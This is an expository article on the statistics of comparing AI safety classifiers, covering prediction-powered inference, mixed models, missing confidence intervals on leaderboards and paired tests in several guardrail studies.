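### Correcting machine labels with human labels

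Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate and remove the machine's bias. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Let Y be the score of a case under the human label and f its score under the machine label. The machine has labelled N cases that have no human label, and both have labelled another n. The estimate of the average is:

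estimate = (average of f over the N cases) + (average of Y − f over the n cases)

The second term, the rectifier, measures how far the machine's labels are from the human ones on average. The variance of the estimate has a part from each sample:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate a classifier's accuracy on 10,000 prompts. People label 500 of them, chosen at random, and a language model labels all 10,000. The classifier matches the language model's labels on 93.0% of the 9,500 prompts without human labels. On the other 500, it matches the language model's labels on 463 and the human labels on 453. The rectifier is (453 − 463)/500, or −2.0 percentage points, and adding it to 93.0% gives a corrected accuracy of 91.0%.

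The standard error depends on how often the two kinds of label lead to different scores. Suppose this happens on 26 of the 500 prompts, 18 in one direction and 8 in the other. The variance of Y − f is then 26/500 − 0.02², or 0.0516, and the standard error of the corrected accuracy is 1.05 points.

| Labels used | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels only | 93.0% | 92.5% to 93.5% |
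| Human labels only | 90.6% | 88.0% to 93.2% |
| Both, with the correction | 91.0% | 88.9% to 93.1% |
| Both, with a tuned weight | 90.9% | 88.9% to 92.8% |

The interval from machine labels alone is very narrow, but it ignores the machine's bias. The last row uses a refinement called PPI++, which starts from the human average and adds only part of the information from the machine labels:

estimate = (average of Y over the n cases) + λ × (average of f over the N cases − average of f over the n cases)

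The weight λ (lambda) is near 0 if the machine labels are uninformative and higher if they track the human labels closely. Here the best value is about 0.71. With ρ now standing for the correlation between human and machine scores, the gain is equivalent to having more human labels:

effective number of human labels = n/(1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

In the example, ρ² is about 0.45, so the 500 human labels combined with the machine labels give about the same precision as 870 human labels alone. Unlimited machine labels would raise this only to about 900. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning a judge if it is below about 0.2. When comparing two classifiers, the relevant correlation is between their case-by-case differences under human labels and those under machine labels. A judge may therefore be useful for measuring accuracy but add little to a comparison.

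Arawjo applied the correction to nine standard tests in about 3.7 million simulated trials with continuous scores and ratings. The nominal rate of false findings was 5%. The corrected tests averaged between 4.4% and 5.3%, and the uncorrected ones 15% to 17%. In the essay example, he repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of 30 human-rated essays per topic, and the corrected test reported a difference in 5% of the repeats. For right-or-wrong labels, he validated only two of the nine tests, both versions of the t-test.

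The correction depends on choosing the cases for human labelling at random. When Arawjo simulated selective labelling, the corrected paired t-test still averaged 5.4% false findings, but it reached 22% in the worst setting. The audit of WildGuardTest would not qualify as a calibration sample, because its creators inspected only the items on which GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators. An evaluator also cannot tune the judge on the labels used for the correction.

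With small samples, the estimate of λ becomes unreliable, and PPI++ can do worse than the human labels alone. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and sets a minimum of 15 in evalstats. Perfect agreement between the judge and the human labels in such a small sample is also misleading, because the formula then treats the judge as free of error. To correct for this, he suggests adding one imaginary error in each direction.

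### Models that estimate the difficulty of each case

The model with which Keller and colleagues jointly estimate ability and difficulty is a generalized linear mixed model. A simple version describes the probability p that a system is right on a case through its log-odds:

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability of the system − difficulty of the case

The model treats the difficulties as random effects, meaning draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses such a model to compare language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 papers, with a normally distributed effect for each paper. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt its own effect in an analysis that includes SafetyBench, a safety test for language models.

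The simple version makes the strong assumptions that difficulties follow a bell curve and that a case that is hard for one system is equally hard for the others on the log-odds scale. Two safety classifiers trained under different policies could easily violate the second assumption, because a prompt about drug use may be easy for one and borderline for the other. A more elaborate model can let difficulty vary by system, but it needs more data. Arawjo notes that any mixed model is hard to fit to a small evaluation.

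Keller and colleagues tested mixed models on simulated data and on their 22 language models. In both settings, the mixed models correctly estimated generalized accuracy, the expected score on similar unseen questions, with less uncertainty than the usual methods. In NIST's comparison of three methods on GPQA-Diamond, the simple average had the widest intervals, an average over repeated runs had narrower ones, and the mixed model had the narrowest. NIST's announcement doesn't give the percentage by which the intervals narrowed, so it provides no basis for planning a smaller test set.

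The fitted model also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question. In NIST's analysis, the language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. Performance on the table task varied more between questions than on the fallacy task, but answers to the same question were more consistent between runs. Adding table questions would therefore reduce the uncertainty, while repeated runs would be more useful for the fallacy task.

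### Simulated and real test sets

A simulation's results depend on the true values the researcher chooses. At 100 cases, the Wald interval's coverage was 92.5% in the experiment by Bowyer and colleagues, 91.3% in Arawjo's simulated data and 94.9% in his subsets of real benchmarks. All three tests used the same formula but had different mixes of true scores.

Some of the simulated systems are also unlike competing safety classifiers. In the main paired experiment by Bowyer and colleagues, the two accuracies were independent draws between 0% and 100%, so they differed by 33 percentage points on average. In their F1 experiment, the average simulated system was right on half its cases. Classifiers A and B are each right on about 92% of their cases, and their accuracies differ by 0.6 points.

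Subsets of real benchmarks have more realistic scores, but studies that use them treat the score on the full benchmark as the true value, which is unknown. If 5% of the benchmark's labels are wrong, the errors affect both the subset and the full-benchmark score, so coverage still looks perfect. Arawjo's collection includes results from two safety tests, SALAD-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, but the systems tested were general language models, not safety classifiers.

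The simulations also draw their cases at random from the population that the interval describes. XSTest's prompts are handwritten rather than randomly drawn, and ToxicChat's come from only one chatbot demo in 2023. A Wilson interval computed from either dataset can therefore be far from a classifier's recall on newer prompts to a different product, even if the method has 95% coverage in every simulation.

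## Published rankings without error bars

Few papers that compare AI systems use any of these methods. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 16.0%, or about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. The screening model had an F1 of 84% on 50 hand-labelled papers, with a margin of error of at least eight points because the sample was so small.

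The 16% is approximate too. A second review of 46 of the papers agreed with the first only moderately, with an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.52 across all the questions. The reviewers recorded only whether a paper used statistics to compare results, although Arawjo, in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, describes the 16% as the share of papers that report any statistics. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, adds that the figure doesn't mean all reported differences are noise. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

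Studies in other areas found similar omissions. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examined tests of AI hiring tools and found that 21 of 28 sets of results had no measure of variability. *FlyAOC* (2026) names five influential tests of AI agents, including SWE-bench and WebArena, whose creators published scores without intervals or significance tests, and attributes this to the cost of running agents. Cost is a poor reason to omit intervals for safety classifiers, because a bootstrap interval can be computed from the verdicts of a single run.

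Bean and colleagues advise benchmark creators to report the sample size, justify its statistical power and give an uncertainty estimate for every main score. They also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their cases at random, although the usual confidence intervals assume random sampling.

### What official guidance recommends

In January 2026 NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models. NIST's accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers.

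Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes parts of the draft. Like NIST's report on statistical models, the draft separates variation between runs from variation due to the choice of items. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item alongside the totals. This may be the most useful recommendation for safety classifiers, because a paired test needs those per-item results, but "consider" is weak wording.

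*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft but gives less help with rankings. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The document tells evaluators that the number of items affects statistical power, which they can check with a power analysis, but it excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

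### OpenAI's table for gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight safety classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which read a written policy and reason about whether a text breaks it. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the company reports their F1 scores on two public test sets and those of four other models, including Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI classifier. The report gives no confidence intervals, but readers can estimate them under a few assumptions.

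OpenAI doesn't state how many cases it used. The margins in the table, calculated with the delta method, assume the full 2022 moderation set (522 unsafe texts out of 1,680) and the test half of ToxicChat (362 toxic prompts out of 5,083). They also assume that the cases are independent and that each model has as many misses as false alarms, so that precision and recall both equal F1.

| Model | F1, moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
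|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9% ± 2.5 | 79.3% ± 3.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9% ± 2.5 | 79.9% ± 3.2 |
| Safety Reasoner | 82.8% ± 2.5 | 81.3% ± 3.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 79.8% ± 2.7 | 81.0% ± 3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.4% ± 2.6 | 76.7% ± 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% ± 2.7 | 75.9% ± 3.5 |

The assumption about misses and false alarms has little effect. A classifier with 75% precision and 93% recall also has an F1 of about 82.9%, with a margin of 2.3 points, and swapping precision and recall gives a margin of 2.6 points. The assumed size of ToxicChat matters more, because the margins in the last column would shrink by about 30% if OpenAI used both halves of the dataset.

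On the moderation set, the two gpt-oss-safeguard models lead Safety Reasoner by 0.1 points. Catching one more unsafe text would raise an F1 of 82.9% by 0.11 points, so the lead amounts to about one text. OpenAI describes this difference as not statistically significant, though it doesn't name the test it used.

On ToxicChat the order changes, and Safety Reasoner leads gpt-oss-safeguard-120b by 2.0 points. Catching 12 more toxic prompts or raising 18 fewer false alarms would produce the same gap. If the two scores came from separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference would be −2.5 to 6.5 points. Both models classified the same prompts, so the real interval is probably narrower. If pairing halves the variance, as Wang typically found and as it roughly did for the F1 scores of A and B, the interval is −1.2 to 5.2 points. Both intervals include zero, so the data don't show which model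 is better.

On the moderation set, gpt-oss-safeguard leads gpt-5-thinking by 3.1 points, but whether that lead is significant depends on how the calculation treats pairing. The interval is −0.5 to 6.7 if the scores are treated as coming from separate samples and 0.5 to 5.7 if pairing halves the variance. Of the 15 comparisons between models on that set, three are significant when the calculation ignores pairing and six when it assumes the usual benefit from pairing. Neither count is corrected for multiple comparisons.

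OpenAI also tested the models on an internal set, where an answer counts as right only if it matches the reference labels for every policy supplied. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model beat gpt-5-thinking by 3.1 points, and the smaller one beat it by 0.4 points, with 43.6% against 43.2%. OpenAI calls it "especially surprising" that its small classifiers beat gpt-5-thinking. Under Wang's rule, the 0.4-point lead would be significant only with about 59,000 cases, or 24,000 if the two models disagreed on just 10% of cases. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the set, so nobody outside the company can calculate an interval for either lead.

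### An average over three unequal test sets

The 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis covers at least 18 configurations of safety classifiers and general language models. Artificial Analysis made it in partnership with NVIDIA, which produces several of the classifiers, but says it did the analysis independently. Each configuration classified 1,699 prompts from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. The headline score is the average of the three F1 scores, which Artificial Analysis weighted equally so that ToxicChat would not dominate.

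Artificial Analysis charts the scores without error bars. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, reports F1 scores for six classifiers on the same three sets. We can use these as typical scores to roughly estimate the uncertainty. The table does this for one of the six classifiers, under the same assumptions as for OpenAI's results.

| Test set | Prompts | Unsafe prompts | F1 | Standard error | Share of the average's variance |
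|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | 362 | 79.5% | 1.6 points | 56% |
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | 754 | 87.9% | 0.9 points | 16% |
| XSTest | 450 | 200 | 94.7% | 1.1 points | 27% |
| Average | | | 87.4% | 0.7 points | |

The average has a margin of error of 1.4 points. XSTest has 6% of the prompts but accounts for 27% of the variance. Across the six classifiers in *Exstill*, XSTest's share of the variance ranges from 27% to 39%. ToxicChat accounts for about half of the variance for each classifier, despite the equal weighting.

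Individual XSTest verdicts nevertheless have the most influence on the average. Catching one more unsafe XSTest prompt raises it by 0.09 points, compared with 0.06 for a toxic ToxicChat prompt and 0.02 for a harmful WildGuardTest prompt. Adding XSTest prompts would also reduce the margin the most per prompt, about five times as much as adding ToxicChat prompts. Another 450 XSTest prompts would lower the margin from 1.4 to 1.3 points, while another 5,083 ToxicChat prompts would lower it to 1.2.

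These figures treat XSTest's prompts as independent. If the prompts had a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 25, as in the earlier example, XSTest would supply 56% of the variance of the average despite being the smallest set, and the margin would rise from 1.4 to 1.8 points.

The six classifiers in *Exstill* average 88.4%, 88.4%, 87.4%, 85.7%, 83.3% and 70.3% over the three sets. If pairing halves the variance, a difference near the top must be about 1.4 points to be significant. The top three classifiers then don't differ significantly from one another, but each of the others differs significantly from the one above it. A Bonferroni correction for the 153 pairs among 18 configurations would raise the threshold to about 2.6 points, and the last two classifiers would be the only neighbours that still differ significantly.

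Several configurations are the same model with its reasoning mode on or off. Two such configurations may disagree on very few prompts, in which case a paired test could distinguish them at gaps much smaller than 1.4 points.

### Thirty thousand prompts

Sampling error is much smaller on the GuardBench leaderboard, which scores 15 classifiers on six large sets. One set contains more than 30,000 English prompts, another contains more than 33,000 English conversations, and the other four contain the translated prompts. The leaderboard ranks classifiers by average F1 and shows no error bars.

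If 58% of the 30,000 English prompts are unsafe, as in the GuardBench collection overall, and F1 is calculated over all of them together, an F1 of 90% has a margin of error of 0.3 points. The same score on XSTest has a margin of 3.1 points. The two best scores on English prompts were 90.37%, for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 8B, and 90.09%, for version 3.1 of the same model. The difference of 0.28 points is still too small to separate them.

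Version 3.1 leads the overall ranking with an average of 86.38%, against 85.51% for version 3.0. Even if a classifier makes the same errors in all five languages, so that the translations add no information, the average's margin of error near the top is only about 0.3 points. Of the 14 gaps between neighbours in the ranking, 11 are larger than the corresponding margin. The exceptions are the gap between fifth and sixth place and the two gaps at the bottom.

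The independence assumption is more doubtful here than for a small set, because the prompts come from many older datasets and those from the same dataset resemble each other. With 1,000 prompts per dataset and a correlation of 0.01 between prompts from the same dataset, 30,000 prompts carry as much information as about 2,700 independent ones. The margin at the top would then be 1.1 points, and eight of the 14 gaps would be too small to separate neighbours.

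IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* claims that Granite Guardian models hold six of the top ten places. The claim holds up well because the lowest of the six, in eighth place with 79.17%, is nearly five points ahead of the classifier in eleventh place. Neither sampling error nor a moderate correlation between prompts could plausibly push it out of the top ten. The claim also doesn't depend on how the six models rank against each other.

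However, the number of top-ten places a developer gets depends partly on how many models it has on the list. IBM has six of the 15 entries, Meta has four, and NVIDIA and Google have two each. A developer with many similar models can take several top-ten places, even if a buyer would use only one of them.

The choice of languages also matters more than sampling error for some classifiers. MD-Judge, from OpenSafetyLab, is eleventh overall because it scores between 66% and 72% on the translated prompts. It is sixth on English prompts and second on English conversations, where it scores 85.87%, 0.35 points behind the leader. A company whose users write only in English would be wrong to dismiss it because of its overall rank.

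### A leaderboard that publishes no sample sizes

HiveTrace, another leaderboard for guardrail models, acknowledges on its methodology page that "small ranking differences may be statistically insignificant" because it publishes neither confidence intervals nor the number of cases in each test. Without the case counts, readers can't calculate even a rough interval from the scores.

HiveTrace's scoring method can also produce more uncertainty than an ordinary average. For each dataset, it takes the harmonic mean of recall and the share of safe cases that the classifier lets through. It then combines the datasets in each group with another harmonic mean, and combines the groups with a geometric mean (the Mth root of the product of M scores).

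As with F1, low scores count for more. Suppose a classifier scores 95% and 60% on the two datasets in a group. The harmonic mean is 73.5%. One more point on the lower score would raise it by about 0.75 points, but one more point on the higher score would raise it by only 0.30. An ordinary average would rise by 0.5 points either way. If the lower-scoring dataset is also small, much of its sampling error passes into the final ranking. HiveTrace uses this method deliberately, so that high scores on easy datasets can't hide a failure, but it makes the sample sizes more important to know.

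### What a table of scores leaves out

A recomputed interval is only a rough substitute for a paired test, because a table of scores doesn't show how often two classifiers disagree. Safety Reasoner leads gpt-oss-safeguard-120b by 2.0 F1 points on ToxicChat. If the two models raise identical false alarms, that lead comes entirely from Safety Reasoner catching 12 more toxic prompts. If they disagree on 36 toxic prompts, the split is 24 to 12, and the chi-squared form of McNemar's test gives a p-value just below 0.05. If they disagree on 80, the split is 46 to 34 and the p-value is 0.18, even though the F1 scores are the same.

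The assumption that pairing halves the variance may be reasonable on average but wrong for a particular pair. *OSGuard* (2026), a test of safety checks on agents that operate computers, reports paired bootstrap intervals for all six pairs of four guardrails. The margins for differences in accuracy range from 5.2 to 7.1 points, although all four guardrails labelled the same cases. A reader could not have calculated these margins from the four accuracy scores alone.

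Developers with case-by-case results can separate real gains from doubtful ones in the same table. *BabelSafe* (2026) compares its own classifier, BabelGuard-7B, with PolyGuard-Qwen on eight multilingual test sets, using 10,000 paired bootstrap draws for each. BabelGuard-7B has significant leads of 6 to 13 F1 points on four sets. On the other four, the differences range from −1 to 2 points, and all the intervals include zero.

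Anyone with the hardware can recover much of the missing information for open-weight classifiers by rerunning them on the public test sets with the same prompts and thresholds. Artificial Analysis publishes the prompts it used, which makes this easier. But Safety Reasoner is not public, so only OpenAI can run a paired test of its place in the gpt-oss-safeguard table.

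## Head-to-head studies that report paired tests

A few researchers have run several classifiers on the same cases and compared the results case by case. Their studies used between 324 and almost 6,000 cases. The gaps between classifiers ranged from a tenth of a point to more than 40 points.

### Ten classifiers on 1,445 prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open-weight classifiers on 935 unsafe and 510 safe prompts. It compared every pair of classifiers using McNemar's test. A Bonferroni correction for the 45 pairs lowered the significance cutoff for each from 5% to 0.11%.

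Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B came first with an accuracy of 85.3%, followed by WildGuard-7B with 82.8% and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B with 81.0%. The other seven scored between 38.0% and 62.4%. Young reports a p-value below 0.001 for Qwen3Guard-8B against each of the other nine, but not how often each pair disagreed.

The claim must be true for the seven weakest classifiers. The best of them got about 331 fewer prompts right than Qwen3Guard, a gap large enough to be significant however their errors overlap. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B got 62 fewer right, which gives a p-value below 0.001 unless it and Qwen3Guard disagree on more than about 350 prompts, a quarter of the set. They probably disagree on fewer, because unrelated errors would produce about 400 disagreements and the two classifiers probably get many of the same prompts wrong.

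WildGuard is the doubtful case. A gap of 2.5 points is about 36 prompts, and the chi-squared statistic is 36² divided by the number of prompts on which the two classifiers disagree. It exceeds 10.83, the threshold for p = 0.001, only if they disagree on at most about 120 prompts, or 8.3% of the set. WildGuard would then have to make at least about 170 of Qwen3Guard's 212 errors.

That much overlap is possible but higher than usual. The regression by Card and colleagues predicts disagreement on about 10% of cases for two models at this level, which would give a p-value of 0.003. Wang's rule of thumb implies about 13% and a p-value of 0.01. Either result would be significant on its own but not at the corrected cutoff.

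A small inconsistency in the scores makes the claim slightly easier to believe. WildGuard's accuracies on older and newer prompts combine to 82.5%, not 82.8%. If 82.5% is right, the gap is 40 prompts and the limit rises to about 150 disagreements. Publishing the two counts for this pair would show whether the claim is correct.

Young reports no tests between the other classifiers, but one of those pairs shows why the size of a gap isn't enough to tell whether it is significant. ShieldGemma-2B scored 62.4% and LlamaGuard-3-1B scored 59.9%, so they are also 2.5 points apart on the same 1,445 prompts. ShieldGemma-2B was right on about 154 more of the safe prompts, and LlamaGuard-3-1B on about 119 more of the unsafe ones. They therefore disagree on at least 273 prompts, which makes the p-value at least about 0.03. That is too high to be significant after the correction, although an equal gap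 at the top of the ranking might be significant.

### The fall on new prompts

Young wrote 145 new prompts and took the other 1,300 from public datasets. Qwen3Guard's accuracy falls from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and the ranking of the classifiers changes. He concludes that benchmark scores can mislead and that classifiers should be judged mainly on how well they generalise.

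However, a larger share of the new prompts than of the public ones is unsafe. Of the new prompts, 135 (93%) are unsafe and ten are safe, while more than a third of the public prompts are safe. A classifier that rarely flags anything will therefore score higher on the public prompts than on the new ones, even if it recognises both kinds of unsafe prompt equally well.

The published figures are enough to separate the two effects, although the paper's counts don't all agree. Its list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, with 610 safe ones instead of 510, and its breakdown of errors gives different sizes for two of the datasets. But the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts reproduce the overall scores only with 510 safe and 935 unsafe prompts, so the results must be based on those counts.

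With these totals, the only unknown is how many of the ten new safe prompts each classifier got right. Trying every value from zero to ten gives a narrow range for recall on the unsafe prompts in each group. The table covers the nine classifiers for which Young reports separate scores.

| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
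| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

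Almost all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop in accuracy comes from the difference in the mix of safe and unsafe prompts between the two groups. Its recall is about the same in both, and it misses nearly four fifths of unsafe prompts. Its accuracy is higher on the public group because that group contains many safe prompts.

The mix explains almost none of Qwen3Guard's fall, because its recall drops by 54 to 62 points, about as much as its accuracy. Chance can't explain the drop either, because the margin of error on 145 prompts is only about eight points. WildGuard and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B also lose at least 30 points of recall. So the three classifiers with the best scores on public prompts did much worse on the new ones, as Young says, but not every classifier did.

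The cause is unknown. The classifiers may have seen the public prompts during training, or the new prompts may be harder. Young acknowledges both possibilities, and also that he may have favoured the kinds of prompt he expected to get past the classifiers.

The new order is a poor guide to which classifier to choose, because a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 93% and beat all nine. The lead at the top is also small, with LlamaGuard-3-1B getting 74 prompts right and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B getting 72. LlamaGuard-3-1B's 25-prompt lead over Qwen3Guard is more reliable, with an uncorrected p-value of at most 0.024 regardless of how their errors overlap.

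The two leaders on the new prompts also have the highest error rates on safe prompts in the study as a whole, at 36% and 34%. The new prompts include only ten safe ones, too few to reveal that weakness. Young suggests that these two may be better choices where new kinds of attack are likely, but a company that followed this advice could block many harmless requests. A fairer test would add several hundred new safe prompts in a similar style and report recall and the false-alarm rate separately.

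### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* whether small classifiers that run on ordinary processors can replace ones that need graphics processors. They collected 43,523 prompts from nine public sources and held back 5,924 for testing, about half of them unsafe. They also tested on an altered copy of those held-back prompts and on 3,296 prompts from five of the sources.

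The researchers used the exact form of McNemar's test to compare each pair of the five models on each of the three sets, making 30 tests. They had trained one of the models, Mamba-130M, for the task. The other four were published classifiers that they used unchanged, including WildGuard-7B and Meta's PromptGuard-86M. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰ in 29 of the 30 tests.

Most of these results are little help in estimating how many cases a close comparison needs. On the main test set, only Mamba-130M was right on 1,962 prompts and only WildGuard was right on 130, a gap of 31 points in accuracy. About 30 prompts would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. A large gap was likely because Mamba-130M had trained on prompts from the same sources as the test set and WildGuard's developers had built it for a broader task.

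The exception is Mamba-130M against PromptGuard on the set of 3,296 prompts, where their accuracies are 96.3% and 97.0%. Mamba-130M alone was right on 59 prompts and PromptGuard alone on 81, which gives a p-value of 0.076. Majhi and colleagues call the two statistically indistinguishable on this set but warn that they aren't interchangeable.

Only 100 of the 3,296 prompts are safe. PromptGuard flagged all 100 and Mamba-130M flagged 42, so 58 of Mamba-130M's 59 wins are safe prompts that it alone classified correctly. All 81 of PromptGuard's wins are unsafe prompts that Mamba-130M missed.

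| | Only Mamba-130M right | Only PromptGuard right |
|---|---|---|
| 3,196 unsafe prompts | 1 | 81 |
| 100 safe prompts | 58 | 0 |
| All prompts | 59 | 81 |

Separate tests on the two rows would each give a p-value far below 10⁻¹⁰. PromptGuard has the higher recall and Mamba-130M has the lower false-alarm rate, so adding the rows together nearly cancels two of the clearest differences in the study. PromptGuard comes out slightly ahead only because 97% of the prompts are unsafe. If half the prompts were safe, the same rates would give Mamba-130M an accuracy of about 78% and PromptGuard 50%.

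F1 also hides the difference. PromptGuard scored 98.4% and Mamba-130M 98.1%, but a program that flagged every prompt would score 98.5%. A paired test of accuracy or F1 is therefore not enough to show that two classifiers are similar. The unsafe and safe cases should also be tested separately.

### Half a point on 5,924 prompts

The same study also includes much closer comparisons, between its five small classifiers. Three are support vector machines, a long-established type of text classifier. One uses word frequencies, another uses the frequencies of short character strings, and the third uses both. The other two classifiers, LightGBM and a random forest, combine many decision trees. Majhi and colleagues list seven of the ten possible pairs for the main test set, without correcting for multiple comparisons.

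| Pair | Split | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and both | 40 to 35 | 0.1 points | 0.64 |
| Words and characters | 85 to 58 | 0.5 points | 0.029 |
| Words and random forest | 115 to 78 | 0.6 points | 0.009 |
| LightGBM and words | 94 to 54 | 0.7 points | 0.0013 |
| LightGBM and both | 90 to 45 | 0.8 points | 0.0001 |
| LightGBM and characters | 121 to 54 | 1.1 points | under 0.0001 |
| LightGBM and random forest | 108 to 31 | 1.3 points | under 0.0001 |

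A Bonferroni correction for ten pairs lowers the cutoff to 0.005. LightGBM's four leads survive it, and the other three differences don't.

The test can detect such small gaps because these classifiers rarely disagree. They learned from the same prompts, and several use the same features, so the disagreement rates in the table are only 1.3% to 3.3%. Detecting a half-point gap with 80% power takes about 7,500 cases when the disagreement rate is 2.4%, but would take about 31,000 if it were 10%.

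Even so, LightGBM's 0.7-point lead over the word-based classifier is less secure than its p-value suggests. Of the 148 prompts on which the two disagreed, LightGBM was right on 94 and the word-based classifier on 54, a net lead of 40. But the error counts elsewhere in the paper put LightGBM only 26 prompts ahead, possibly because the tests used slightly different versions of the classifiers. With a lead of 26 and the same 148 disagreements, the exact p-value would be about 0.04, which would not be significant after the correction.

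### Four guardrails for computer-use agents

*OSGuard* tests four guardrails that judge an AI agent's proposed actions on a computer. Each guardrail receives the user's instruction, the current screen and a proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The test has 324 actions with human labels. Three of the guardrails are general language models with a safety prompt, and the fourth is DeAction, a published method run here on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

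| Pair | Gap in accuracy, with 95% margin | Implied disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeAction | 21.9 ± 5.6 points | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7 ± 5.2 points | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.1 | 16.6 ± 5.9 points | 32% |
| GPT 5.1 and DeAction | 5.3 ± 7.1 points | 43% |
| GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1 ± 6.2 points | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeAction | 2.2 ± 5.6 points | 27% |

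Gemini's leads over the other three classifiers are clear, and would remain so after a Bonferroni correction for six pairs, which would widen the intervals by about a third. The intervals for the remaining three pairs include zero, so Gemini ranks first and the order of the other classifiers is unknown.

The last column comes from working backwards through the formula for the standard error of a paired difference. These guardrails disagree on 27% to 43% of the actions, many times the rate among the small classifiers, so pairing reduces the variance by only 11% to 45%, compared with the half that Wang typically found. At these disagreement rates, detecting the three smaller gaps with 80% power would take about 1,200, 2,700 and 4,300 actions.

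Gemini is clearly more accurate than GPT 5.1 overall, but the test doesn't establish which is better at identifying unsafe actions, the most important question. About 42 of the 54 actions in Gemini's lead come from one of the test's four sources, which consists mostly of harmless actions unrelated to the task. GPT 5.1 often fails to recognise those as unrelated. The published precision and F1 scores imply that GPT 5.1 correctly labels about 73% of the 128 unsafe actions and Gemini about 69%, a difference of about five actions that could easily be chance.

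*OSGuard* also reports an experiment in which an agent carried out 45 complete tasks, first without a guardrail and then with Gemini's. The number of tasks it completed unsafely fell from 17 (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%). The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe. Since two tasks were no longer completed unsafely and none became unsafe, the exact p-value is 0.5. Significance at the 5% level would require at least six such improvements, so an experiment with 45 tasks could have detected only a much larger benefit.

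### A stable order from small samples

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, reaches a seemingly more encouraging conclusion about small test sets. He tested general language models and dedicated classifiers on about 200 cases from each of seven public sets, with half the cases unsafe. His main ranking covers five general models acting as classifiers under one fixed prompt. The F1 in this ranking is the average of the scores for the unsafe and safe classes.

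| Model | F1 | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.4% | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.3% | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.3% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 63.9% | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Hu checked whether 200 cases per set were enough by drawing smaller random samples from them, 200 times at each size. With 50 cases per set, 92% of the draws gave the same ranking as the full data, and with 100, all of them did.

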